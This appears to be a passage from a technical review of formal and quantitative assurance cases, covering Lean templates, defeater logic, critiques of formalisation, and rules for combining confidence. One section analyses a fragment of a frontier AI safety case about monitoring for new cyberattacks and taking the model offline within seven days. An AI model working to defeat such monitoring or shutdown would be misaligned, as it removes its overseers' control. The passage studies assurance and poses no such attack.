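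Much of this work uses templates, which are argument patterns that engineers can reuse. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give the example of a claim that some property P holds for every x in a set S. The template divides S into parts X₁ to Xₙ and creates a subclaim for each part. The argument is valid if

S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

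that is, if the parts together cover all of S. The proof is short. Any x in S belongs to at least one part, and the subclaim for that part gives P(x). Once Lean has checked this proof, engineers who reuse the template have to prove only that their own parts cover S.

Suppose the brake's engineers want to show that the car stops within 25 metres from every speed up to 50 km/h. They argue separately for 0 to 30 km/h and for 31 to 50. A reviewer might accept this, but Lean would not accept a proof that the two ranges cover every speed, because 30.5 is in neither. Starting the second range at 30 fixes the argument.

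This strictness is harder to apply to evidence. In *PLACIDUS* (2024), which defines a small version of Goal Structuring Notation inside Lean, the evidence for a goal is a proof of the goal's statement. A report of 30,000 successful trials is not a proof that the detector's failure rate is below one in 10,000. Someone would have to add an assumption connecting the two, which Lean would accept without proof. In an example from Murphy and colleagues, a model checker confirms that an alarm always leads to a safe state. This result supports one of three subclaims. Expert opinion supports the other two, which are that the formula captures the intended property and that a successful check rules out violations.

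The newer work also deals with product lines, families of products that share most of their parts. A car with ten independent options comes in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, and nobody wants to write that many safety cases. Murphy and colleagues mark each part of a single case with the options to which it applies. For an analysis f to work on the whole family, its extended version f↑ must satisfy

f↑(family) restricted to version c = f(version c)

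Analysing the family and then selecting one car must give the same result as analysing that car alone. If only cars with a tow bar need extra evidence about stopping distance, the combined case must require it for exactly those cars. Murphy and colleagues formalised their templates for such families in Lean and used the method on a line of medical devices. In *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases*, Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021) had earlier used Lean to verify an analysis that finds which parts of such a safety case a change affects.

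### Arguments with unresolved doubts

All these methods check for support, but a safety case under review also contains objections. The CLARISSA project, which developed tools for Assurance 2.0, includes these objections, called defeaters, in the logic. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *CLARISSA* (2023), ask safety-case writers to use ordinary sentences but make every step deductive. A separate program, s(CASP), then reasons about a translation of the case.

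Before the translation, the author describes each claim with three fields, for an object, a property and an environment. For C1, these would be the emergency brake, "safe enough" and town traffic at up to 50 km/h. The software then converts the entire case into a logic program. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (2024), give the general rule for an argument step:

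parent claim ← subclaims, sideclaims, −defeater

The commas mean "and", and −defeater means that the defeater is false. If a step has no defeater, its rule omits this last condition. To prove C1, s(CASP) finds the rule for C1 and tries to prove each of its conditions, then their conditions, and so on down to the evidence.

A claim can be true, false or unsupported. Suppose a reviewer objects to C4 because a stopped car might roll into someone. This is an ordinary defeater, which calls C4 into question. The reviewer could instead attach an exact defeater, which states the opposite of C4 and stands in for its usual support. The results differ:

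| State of the defeater | C4 with an ordinary defeater | C4 with an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | True, if its other support holds | True |
| Not yet investigated | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Confirmed | Unsupported | False |

In the last row, C1 is unsupported even when C4 is false. The rule gives conditions that are enough to establish C1, so failing to meet them doesn't prove C1 false. Keeping "unsupported" separate from "false" prevents an unfinished safety case from being mistaken for proof of danger, and an uninvestigated doubt from being overlooked.

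s(CASP) can also use the fields to look for contradictory descriptions, or for test results without the coverage report that a rule requires. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues stress in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) that the program also shows why it could not prove a claim, so an engineer can see which condition failed.

These checks depend on what people enter. Murugesan and colleagues describe a safety case for a student driver that includes the claim that the driver has had no accidents and a testimonial that mentions a minor one. A program can find that contradiction only if somebody enters the accident as a property. One of CLARISSA's completeness checks requires authors to use every listed combination of object, property and environment at least once. Like scenario coverage, this check can't find a combination that nobody listed.

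The project's main public example is ArduCopter, open-source software that flies a drone on surveillance missions. Its case argues that the developers specified the right behaviour, that the software implements it and that the software has no unacceptable effects. The CLARISSA team recorded defeaters throughout. Most were about weak justifications or missing evidence. People noticed these problems, and the logic then kept them visible.

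### What the languages express and what the tools do alone

| Approach | Input | Language | Check | Output | Published case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Architecture model and rules | Logic over finite sets of components | Whether the rules prove the claim for this design | Tree of proved or failed claims | Unmanned aircraft |
| Isabelle/SACM | English claims, models and theorems | English linked to higher-order logic | Whether links work and theorems have proofs | Linked document with error messages | Tokeneer door system |
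| Lean templates | Claims written as mathematics | Lean's general mathematical language | Whether the subclaims imply the parent | Checked proof or an unproved condition | Medical devices |
| CLARISSA | Claims with three fields, and defeaters | Logic program | Whether the top claim follows despite the defeaters | True, false or unsupported, with reasons | ArduCopter drone |

These languages might not reveal that C9, the claim about grip, is missing. CLARISSA would accept the step to C2 without it if the step's author did, although it might find a mismatch if someone had entered "dry road" as the environment for the brake circuits. Resolute would trace the connection from the camera to the brakes, but it wouldn't check grip because the road isn't part of the car's architecture.

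Isabelle and Lean can express the stopping-distance calculation that exposes the gap, but engineers would first have to write the equations and might have to guide the proof. Resolute and s(CASP) search for proofs automatically, although a badly written function can make Resolute's search run forever.

Checking simple implications between whole claims is fast and fully automatic. Rushby noted in 2010 that solvers for a richer logic that includes arithmetic could often handle thousands of constraints in seconds. Most of the human effort therefore goes into the translation. CLARISSA's developers added a language model to fill in the three fields, but in 2024 they considered its help limited. *Trusta* (2023) also combines language models with formal methods.

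### Would a checker find the mistakes people make?

Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, questioned whether this effort was worthwhile. Graydon searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety or security arguments and selected 20 papers. Several suggested benefits, but none had substantial evidence for them. Eleven proposed rewriting all or part of the argument's content in symbolic logic. Only one of these tried to show that real arguments contain the errors that such logic can catch.

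The objection depends on a distinction between two kinds of error. A formal fallacy is a flaw in an argument's structure, such as using the conclusion as one of its own premises. A program can find it without knowing what the words mean. An informal fallacy depends on meaning. Graydon illustrates this with a short program about a fictional company, Desert Bank:

- Desert Bank is a bank.
- A bank is next to a river.
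- If one thing is an example of another, it is next to whatever the other is next to.

From these lines, a computer correctly derives that Desert Bank is next to a river. The first line uses "bank" for a business and the second for the side of a river, but the program uses one symbol for both. The brake's safety case could fail in the same way. Suppose "detection" means a report from one camera image in C5 and from three successive images in C6. The computer would still accept the step to C2, although the argument leaves out the time needed for the other two images.

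The one paper that offered evidence cited a study by Greenwell and colleagues, who had examined three real safety cases. According to Graydon, they found 45 fallacies:

| Fallacy | Instances | Why a proof checker could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasons for a claim | 16 | The author can state a rule that links unsuitable evidence to the claim |
| Misleading or ambiguous language | 10 | One symbol can stand for two things |
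| Missing key evidence | 5 | The program can't tell what evidence a claim needs |
| Irrelevant material (red herring) | 5 | The author can write a rule that uses it |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | The author can assert the generalisation as a premise |
| Wrong conclusion from the evidence | 3 | The author can assert that the conclusion follows |
| Assuming that the whole is like its parts | 2 | The program lacks facts about how the parts interact |

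None of the seven kinds is strictly formal. Graydon gives the example of a rule that code meets its deadlines if it has passed unit tests and a review. A prover would apply this rule correctly every time, even though neither activity establishes how long the code takes to run.

Formalisation could also make systems less safe. Many of the managers, mechanical engineers and operators who use safety cases to make decisions don't read logic. If they misunderstand a formal argument, they may introduce more errors than the checker removes. Graydon adds that reviewers can't read only the informal parts, since a premise may look harmless until they see how the argument uses it. For instance, a measured execution time may be accurate only if nothing interrupts the task.

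The counts are strong evidence that safety cases contain informal fallacies, but weaker evidence that they don't contain formal ones. They come from three cases, and Greenwell's categories did not separate formal from informal errors. Two reviewers examined each case, and each missed fallacies that the other reported, so they may have missed formal fallacies too. Graydon concluded that the value of formalisation was unknown, and credited only Rushby with clearly presenting the benefits as a hypothesis to test.

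### Three replies, and the missing measurements

Supporters can reply that formalisation exposes hidden premises before any program runs. When Rushby formalised the published case with three hazards, he found no clear connection between its paragraph about software integrity levels and the rest. Presumably the fault trees assumed a certain software failure rate and the integrity levels were meant to justify it, but this was missing from the text. Such an unstated link is close to the informal fallacies in Greenwell's list. However, Rushby noticed it while writing the formulas, and a careful author might have noticed it by writing out each step in plain English.

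Some formal rules also make particular informal errors harder to commit. Lean's template for dividing a set requires a proof that the parts cover the whole set, which blocks one kind of hasty generalisation. This proof doesn't show that the set itself includes every case that can occur. For example, Lean can establish that two ranges cover every speed up to 50 km/h, but not that the car never goes faster.

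The second reply is that formal arguments support what-if checks. An assessor who doubts one document can switch it off and see at once whether the top claim still follows. Graydon responded that readers can trace the same dependency by hand on a diagram, and that switching evidence on or off is too crude when the evidence may be only slightly wrong. If a measured delay of 0.08 seconds were really 0.09, C6 would still hold, but at 0.12 it would not. The switch is more useful in a large case with several independent lines of support, where tracing by hand is slow.

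The third reply, that a program can recheck the argument after every change, seems the strongest, because no human reviewer will repeat a full review after every software update. Resolute's rules exposed the radio connection as soon as it appeared in the model. In 2024, Varadarajan and colleagues simulated a code change that introduced log4j, a software library with a known security weakness. Their tools reran the affected analyses, found that a required property no longer held and attached a defeater to the corresponding claim. But the check depends on its rules being correct, and rerunning it won't reveal an error in them.

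Graydon proposed experiments that could measure these benefits. One group of volunteers would search an argument for informal fallacies only, and another would search it for both formal and informal fallacies. The difference in time would show how much work automatic checking could save, and the number of formal fallacies that the second group missed would show whether people need it. Other volunteers would read the same argument in logic and in ordinary language, to compare their speed and understanding.

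The later papers on Isabelle/SACM and CLARISSA do not report such comparisons. Nemouchi and colleagues and Varadarajan and colleagues demonstrate their tools on Tokeneer and ArduCopter but don't measure whether reviewers find more errors with them. The timings from Yan and colleagues' robot studies cover the work of writing and rerunning formal assertions, so they address only the part of Graydon's question about effort.

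## Calculating confidence from the evidence up to the top claim

A program can confirm that C1 follows from the claims below it, but those claims are uncertain. To calculate how much confidence to place in C1, an assessor can assign a probability to each claim at the bottom of the argument. A program then combines these probabilities step by step up to C1. The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to choose the rule for combining the probabilities.

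Suppose an assessor of the emergency brake starts from these illustrative figures:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| C3: needless braking is rare enough | 95% |
| C4: the hazard list is complete | 90% |
| C5: the detector rarely misses a pedestrian | 95% |
| C6: the controller always responds in time | 99% |
| C8: both brake circuits rarely fail | 98% |
| C9: the road always gives enough grip | 90% |

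### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, used two simple rules. The first multiplies the confidences, treating a sideclaim like any other subclaim:

confidence in parent = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their probabilities. C2 depends on C5, C6, C8 and C9, so its confidence is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90, or 83%. Multiplying this by the figures for C3 and C4 gives 71% for C1.

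The second rule adds the doubts:

doubt in parent ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The probability that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. This holds however the claims are related. The six doubts add up to 33%, so the assessor should be at least 67% confident in C1. If the doubts add up to more than 100%, the rule gives a confidence of zero.

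Both rules calculate the probability that every premise is true. The brake might be safe enough even if one premise is false, for example because drivers slow down on wet roads. The results are therefore lower limits on the confidence in C1, but the product is a reliable limit only if the claims are independent.

The limits fall quickly as a case grows. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) reports an average of 144 claims and 110 items of evidence across six published cases. If an assessor were 99% confident in each of 110 items and certain of everything else, the product rule would give 33% confidence in the top claim, and the sum-of-doubts rule would give zero. Reaching 95% under either rule would require about 99.95% confidence in every item.

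Both rules also give lower scores to more careful arguments. Without C9, the product for the brake would be 79% instead of 71%, so an argument that left out wet roads would score higher than the corrected one. The layout of the argument also makes no difference, since the same six numbers give the same product however the engineers group them.

### Seven components of an AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both rules on a small part of a safety case for an advanced AI model. The case argues that releasing the model doesn't create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. One claim in it is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it:

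- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

There is also a sideclaim that these activities follow each other without delay. Each subclaim has its own evidence and a sideclaim about that evidence, which makes seven components in all. If every component has the same confidence p, multiplying the confidences gives 95% when p⁷ = 0.95, and subtracting the sum of doubts from 1 gives 95% when 7p − 6 = 0.95. Both equations give a p of about 99.3%.

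Barrett and colleagues expected this to be extremely hard. To judge the third subclaim, for instance, an assessor has to predict whether executives would shut down the model despite the cost. The full safety case has many more components. Even 95% may be too low when the possible harm is severe.

They also worked through the same fragment with lower, hypothetical figures. Confidence in the three subclaims was 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to about 22%, or 20% once the sideclaim is included. The doubts add up to 115%, so the second rule, the sum of doubts, gives zero. With confidence this low, the three subclaims might never all be true together, for all an assessor knows. The sum of doubts doesn't require the subclaims to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues mistakenly list independence among its assumptions.

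### A formula for each kind of support

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use. They still require every subclaim to be true when they check the logic. To calculate confidence, they now choose a formula based on why the argument has several subclaims.

They picture all the ways in which the parent claim could be false as an area, and each subclaim as ruling out part of it. Confidence in the parent is the share of the area that the subclaims rule out together. For two subclaims with confidence a and b, this is

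a + b − overlap

a + b counts the overlap twice, so it has to be subtracted once. Most of the new formulas differ only in their assumptions about the overlap.

**Diverse** subclaims support the same parent by different methods, such as testing a program and analysing its code without running it. If the methods fail independently, the second rules out the same share of what the first covers as it does of the whole area. The overlap is then a × b, and the formula becomes

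a + b − ab = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The doubt in a parent claim is the product of the doubts in its subclaims. If the subclaims have confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the doubt in the parent is 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.003, so confidence in the parent is 0.997.

If one subclaim rules out only what another already rules out, it is **contained** in the other and adds nothing. The overlap equals the smaller confidence, so the combined confidence is the larger one, here 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby see little reason to build such an argument. The formula is mainly useful as a cautious substitute for the previous formula when nobody can show that two methods are independent.

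**Partitioned** subclaims each deal with a separate part of the area, such as one hazard or one component, so there is no overlap. The assessor estimates confidence within each part and weights it by that part's share of the total risk:

confidence in parent = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Equal weights give the ordinary average, 0.85. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give 0.45 + 0.255 + 0.16 = 0.865.

**Cumulative** subclaims describe stages that build on each other, as in the plan for taking an AI model offline. All the stages have to succeed, so the assessor multiplies the confidence in the first by the confidence in the second if the first succeeds, and so on:

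confidence in parent = P(c₁) × P(c₂ if c₁) × P(c₃ if c₁ and c₂)

This calculation needs extra information about how the stages depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that success at the first stage raises confidence in the second from 0.85 to 0.89, and that success at both raises confidence in the third from 0.8 to 0.95. Confidence in the whole chain is then 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761.

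Here are all the results, including those of the older rules:

| Assumed relationship | Calculation | Confidence in parent |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relationship unknown (sum of doubts) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent (product) | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative (chain) | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
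| Partitioned, unequal weights | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| Contained | largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Diverse | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

The doubt at the bottom of the table is 150 times smaller than at the top, although the three subclaims have the same confidence throughout. Better evidence changes the result much less than the choice of formula does. If the engineers did enough extra work to halve all three doubts, the ordinary average would rise from 0.85 to 0.925, whereas relabelling the subclaims as diverse would raise the result to 0.997 without any extra work. Even three subclaims at 60% each would give 0.936 under the diversity formula, which is more than the original subclaims give under averaging.

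A program can't detect a wrong label from the diagram, because a parent with three subclaims looks the same whichever label is correct. It can only require the author to choose a label and justify it, so that a reviewer can challenge the choice.

### What an average of confidences means

The partition formula is the easiest to misuse. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from a second, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards at once. Confidence in the three corresponding subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The average weighted by share of risk is 90.5%, and multiplying it by the 99% confidence in the sideclaim that the parts are separate and complete gives 89.6%.

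If the parent claim is that the system handles every hazard, 90.5% can't be the probability that the claim is true. The claim is false if any part is false, so it can't be more likely than its least likely part, which is 80%. The 90.5% is better understood as the share of the total risk that the developers have probably dealt with. That share is useful to know, but it differs from confidence as Bloomfield and Rushby define it.

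A weighted average is a true probability when exactly one of the parts will apply, as with the detector's miss rates in daylight, at dusk and on wet nights. It isn't a true probability for C1, because the car has to avoid both missed braking and needless braking.

Bloomfield and Rushby also average confidence where the subclaims don't divide the risk. In one example, they argue that a program is correct because it passed its tests (97%), its specification is correct (99%) and the test oracle is correct (92%). They average these to get 96%. But the tests mean little if the oracle is wrong, so the three subclaims depend on each other, and multiplying them would give 88%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the dependence and then analyse the example with a Bayesian network, which can represent it.

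A smaller problem is that the chain formula's 22% for taking the AI model offline is exact only for the claim that all three stages meet their own deadlines. They call it exact because each stage presupposes the one before, but the parent claim requires only that the total be at most seven days. A developer who updated the safety case in three days could take two days over the shutdown and still satisfy the parent claim. The 22% is therefore another lower limit for that claim.

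### How a second analysis can lower the result

Diverse evidence should increase confidence, since an assessor who already trusts the tests gains a second reason to believe the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby return to their claim that a program has no unreachable code. Testing supports it with 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, supports it with 90%. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

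They then multiply by confidence in the sideclaim that the methods are diverse and independent enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%. The assessor was 95% confident before the static analysis, so the analysis lowered confidence even though it found nothing wrong. This goes further than their comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. Under this formula, the developers should leave out the analysis unless they are at least 95.5% sure of the sideclaim.

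This happens because the multiplication treats the parent as having no support in the 10% of cases where the sideclaim is false. That may be a reasonable precaution for a sideclaim such as C4, because an unlisted hazard could make the brake unsafe even if the other claims hold. But if testing and static analysis are not independent, the test results still provide some support for the parent.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't consider the obvious alternative here, which is to fall back on the better of the two subclaims when independence fails:

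0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.9905

This gives about 99%, and adding the analysis can no longer reduce confidence. The calculation uses the law of total probability, which weights the result in each possible situation by that situation's probability and adds them up. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same law at the end of their report to estimate risk, with one risk figure if the safety case is right and another if it is wrong.

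The fallback may be too generous. Suppose the two methods aren't independent because both rely on the same faulty list of the program's files. Neither method would check code missing from that list, so discovering the problem should also reduce the assessor's confidence in testing. The sideclaim may also cover more than independence, since in Bloomfield and Rushby's diagram it concerns whether the two subclaims are enough. An assessor would have to state how much confidence remains if each condition fails. The result could be anywhere between 89.5% and 99%, or lower if the original 95% was too high.

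Independence is especially important when the subclaims are weak. If confidence in each of two subclaims is 49%, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence overall. The true figure could be as low as 49% if they rule out the same problems, or as high as 98% if they rule out entirely different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several assumptions, which a program can do in moments, and investigating further if the result changes much.

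### One bad subclaim among twenty

The best-known criticism of such calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway. They examined 12 techniques and, for nine of them, found examples that gave implausible results. Where they could, they built these examples by making small changes to ones that the techniques' inventors had published.

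One technique, by Ayoub and colleagues, scores each claim with belief functions but combines separate hazards by averaging. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards, where formal proofs show that the developers have eliminated 20 of them. Each proof scores 0.8, and the whole system scores 0.801. They then supposed that somebody had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so its proof didn't show what it was meant to. When they cut that proof's score to 0.05, the overall score fell only to 0.765.

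In another version, all the proofs were sound, but operating records showed that the 21st hazard occurred far more often than its limit allowed. The overall score was still 0.777. An assessor who looked only at the overall score might approve the system without investigating either problem.

Averages also depend on how finely the developers divide the hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged the first 19 hazards into one without changing the system or the quality of the evidence. They report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, but the second figure appears to be a mistake, because dividing by the three remaining hazards instead of the original 21 gives 0.555. The corrected drop is still large, but it no longer supports their conclusion that merging the hazards makes an acceptable argument unacceptable, at least by the test they were applying.

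Bloomfield and Rushby restate the objection with simpler numbers. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If a developer splits the first into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, even though the weak subclaim is still at 50%.

Multiplication has the opposite fault. In Cyra and Górski's technique, assessors rate their confidence on a scale from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". When Graydon and Holloway applied it to 20 hazards, they were sure that four were under control, and had very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about the other three. The result was very low confidence in the safety of the system. The result was the same when they were sure about 19 hazards and had almost no evidence about the last one.

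The low result from multiplying confidences can be correct. If an assessor is 97% confident that each of 20 hazards is under control, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all 20 are under control is 54%. If the doubts all have the same cause, such as a careless analyst, it could be as high as 97%. With no information about how the doubts are related, it could be as low as 40%. The single figure of 54% doesn't distinguish this system from one where 19 hazards are certain to be under control and the assessor is 54% confident about the other. The two systems need different remedies, so an assessor needs to see the individual confidences as well as the combined figure.

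### The reply that unsound cases never reach the calculation

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that these examples don't threaten their method, because they calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument sound. Reviewers would not accept that the hazard with the worthless proof was under control. That would leave its claim and every claim above it unsupported, and the assessment would stop before anyone calculated an average. Reviewers would also treat the operating records as a defeater and deal with them at this stage. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and the sum of doubts as main methods, but suggest keeping them as warnings because a weak subclaim changes both sharply.

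They call the splitting example contrived because hazards and components usually divide in natural ways. They add that if a developer split one test campaign into ten parts, each part would support less confidence than the whole, and confidence in the parent claim would change only as much as it should.

We can check this with the brake's tests if, for illustration, we treat the statistical confidence level as the assessor's confidence. The 30,000 clean demands support C5 with 95% confidence. If we split them into ten sets of 3,000, each set supports C5 with only 26% confidence. Averaging these ten subclaims with another subclaim at 50% gives 28%, compared with 72.5% before the split. The evidence is the same, but the result changes by more than in the original example, and it falls instead of rising. The ten sets are repeated tests of one claim, so their doubts should be multiplied, which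 gives 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%, the same doubt as before the split.

Weighting each subclaim by the risk it covers is a better defence. If the first subclaim covers half the risk, its ten pieces should share half the weight, at 5% each. The average then stays at 72.5% however many pieces there are. Graydon and Holloway note that the published examples gave every hazard the same weight and included no guidance on choosing weights. Someone therefore has to estimate how much risk each hazard carries, and a reviewer has to be able to check that estimate.

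They also expected supporters to dismiss their examples as unrealistic, so they had reused the weights and formulas of the original papers. A technique might still work well in most cases, but they wanted experiments to establish this. For one test, they suggested having several people write different, acceptable arguments for the same system and checking whether the technique gives those arguments similar scores.

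### Where "true" begins

The reply about soundness works well when a subclaim is clearly false or unsupported. It is less convincing when a subclaim is probably true, because the logical check either accepts a subclaim or doesn't. Reviewers have to decide how much confidence they need to treat a claim as true.

In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the weight of evidence must cross "some threshold". Barrett and colleagues looked for a value and found none, presumably because the value depends on the system and what is at stake. Two years later, Bloomfield and Rushby described the premises of a safety case as "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain, but still required them to be true for the argument to be sound. They address this by asking reviewers to continue until no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. This is a sensible instruction for a reviewer, but a program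 can't apply it, and two reviewers may stop at different points.

In the example that Bloomfield and Rushby took from Barrett and colleagues, the subclaim that monitoring detects every new cyberattack within a day has a confidence of 48%, so it is more likely false than true. By Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule, the assessment should have stopped there. They carry the figure through the chain formula anyway to demonstrate the arithmetic. Software that calculates confidence without a separate check would do the same.

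Suppose reviewers accept any subclaim in which they have at least 70% confidence. A system passes if they are 99% confident that it handles each of 19 hazards and 70% confident that it handles a twentieth. The average confidence is 97.6%, but the probability that the system handles all 20 hazards is at most 70%. Raising the threshold to 95% doesn't solve the problem, because if confidence is exactly 95% for each hazard and the doubts are independent, the probability that the system handles all 20 is only 36%.

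Bloomfield and Rushby expected developers to use these figures mainly for less critical systems, to decide how much assurance work they can save. The threshold for evidence is also likely to be lowest in these systems, because Bloomfield and Rushby allow developers to lower it to reduce costs. More subclaims of middling confidence would then pass the logical check, and an average would hide them.

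Reviewers could instead work backwards from the confidence they want in the top claim. To guarantee 95% confidence in a claim that needs all 20 subclaims, however those subclaims are related, they must keep the total doubt to 5% or less. If they divide that doubt equally, they would have to reject any subclaim with less than 99.75% confidence. This threshold would answer Graydon and Holloway's objection to averaging, but it is still a way of summing doubts, and few real subclaims would meet it.

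## Bayesian networks, belief functions and fuzzy levels

Each simple confidence formula assumes one relationship between the subclaims of an argument step, such as independence. A Bayesian network lets an assessor describe more complicated relationships. It is a diagram whose nodes stand for uncertain facts, with an arrow wherever one fact directly affects the probability of another. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When the assessor enters an observation, software uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the other nodes.

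### A network for one test result

Bloomfield and Rushby build a network for a program that has to pass its tests. The developers derive both the program and the test oracle from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can spoil both. If the brake's specification described pedestrians only as people standing up, for example, the detector and the oracle might both ignore someone who had fallen, and the test would pass. These are the network's inputs:

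| Fact | Probability |
|---|---|
| The specification is correct | 99% |
| The specification looks testable | 95% if it is correct, 20% if not |
| The system is correct | 99% if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
| The oracle is correct | Correct specification: 99% if it looks testable, 70% if not. Incorrect specification: 2% and 1% |
| A correct system passes | 100% with a correct oracle, 50% with a bad one |
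| An incorrect system passes | 5% with a correct oracle, 30% with a bad one |

In the published results, an incorrect system passes with a probability of 33%. The total probability of an incorrect system is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 1.49%. The pass probability is so high because a third of that total comes from incorrect specifications, and in those cases the oracle is almost certainly bad too. If the developers may start testing only when the specification looks testable, most incorrect specifications never reach testing. Incorrect specifications then account for only a tenth of the incorrect systems, and the probability that an incorrect system passes falls to 13%.

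However, the inputs in the table don't produce these results. They give 14% without the testability rule and 8% with it. Changing the table's last entry from 30% to 86% gives exactly the published figures. Somebody may have entered 30 for a pass and 5 for a failure, and the software may have scaled the two numbers to add up to 100%. The network's overall behaviour is still plausible, so a reviewer who looked only at the results would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

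With the published figures, passing the test raises an assessor's confidence that the system is correct only from 98.5% to 99.5%. Failing lowers it to 59%, so a system that fails is still more likely than not to be correct. An assessor who began at 50% and accepted the same pass rates would reach only 75% after a pass. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they "plucked from the air" all these probabilities. They value the network for showing which relationships matter, in this case the quality of the oracle.

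### Links that the argument diagram lacks

In the argument diagram for the same program, each subclaim has an arrow to its parent, but no arrow links the specification to the oracle. Yet the connection between those two is the main reason incorrect systems pass so often. Software that converts the diagram into a network can't add the missing arrow, so a person who understands how the developers work has to.

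Denney, Pai and Habli proposed deriving a Bayesian network from the safety argument. Their network has an arrow from each claim to its parent, plus extra nodes for whether the argument is sufficient and its context appropriate. It leaves out dependencies between subclaims, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider modelling these dependencies the main reason to use a Bayesian network.

It also calculates each parent as a weighted average, so strong subclaims can hide a weak one. Graydon and Holloway reconstructed its published example, about an aircraft's airspeed sensor, and found that the most likely level of confidence in the top claim was "high". When they supposed that the sensor had failed more often than its limit allowed, the most likely level fell only to "medium", although the aircraft depended on the sensor.

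Networks drawn by hand can lose connections too. One pattern in the SERENE project's manual of network patterns for safety has a node for how often failures occur and another for how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway compared two systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. The most frequent failure was the mildest in one system and the most severe in the other. The pattern gave both systems the same level of safety because it didn't record which severity belonged to which frequency.

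### Trusting a system without trusting its hazard list

Graydon and Holloway tested a method that Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng published in 2012, which uses one fixed network pattern for every argument step. In the method's example, a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. The assessor is 90% confident that they have, and 85% confident that the hazard list is complete. The network gives 89.460% confidence that the system is safe.

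When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% and changed nothing else, confidence in safety fell only from 89.996% to 86.404%. Bloomfield and Rushby misquote the 0.1% as 0.01%. An assessor almost certain that the developers had overlooked a hazard would therefore still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

All three results fit a simple formula, where c is confidence in the hazard list:

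confidence in safety = 0.90 × c + 0.864 × (1 − c)

The 0.864 is the confidence that remains if the list is incomplete. It is high because, in the pattern's probability table, an incomplete list undermines the argument at most one time in five. The method's inventors described that table as "very arbitrary".

Other methods amount to the same formula with a different constant. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the sideclaim, which sets the constant to zero. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, prefer to label claims "true", "false" or "uncertain", and they make a parent "uncertain" unless its sideclaim is true. They note that counting "uncertain" as 50% could turn this into a calculation, but advise against it because the number would look more precise than the knowledge behind it.

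| Method | Assumed confidence in safety if the list is incomplete | Result at c = 99.9% | Result at c = 85% | Result at c = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network pattern | 86.4% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| "Uncertain" counted as 50% | 50% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Multiplication by the sideclaim | 0% | 89.9% | 76.5% | 0.1% |

The argument in the last column would fail Bloomfield and Rushby's soundness check, but at 85% the results still range from 76.5% to 89.5%, entirely because of a constant built into each method. An assessor should choose that constant for the system being assessed. For the emergency brake, this means judging how likely an overlooked hazard is to make the car unsafe. A Bayesian network can include that judgement, but in a fixed pattern the constant is already set.

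### Belief functions leave some doubt unassigned

If an assessor is 60% confident that the brake's hazard list is complete, probability theory assigns the other 40% to its being incomplete, even if the assessor has little evidence of a missing hazard and does not know whether there is one. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, represents evidence against a claim separately from a lack of evidence.

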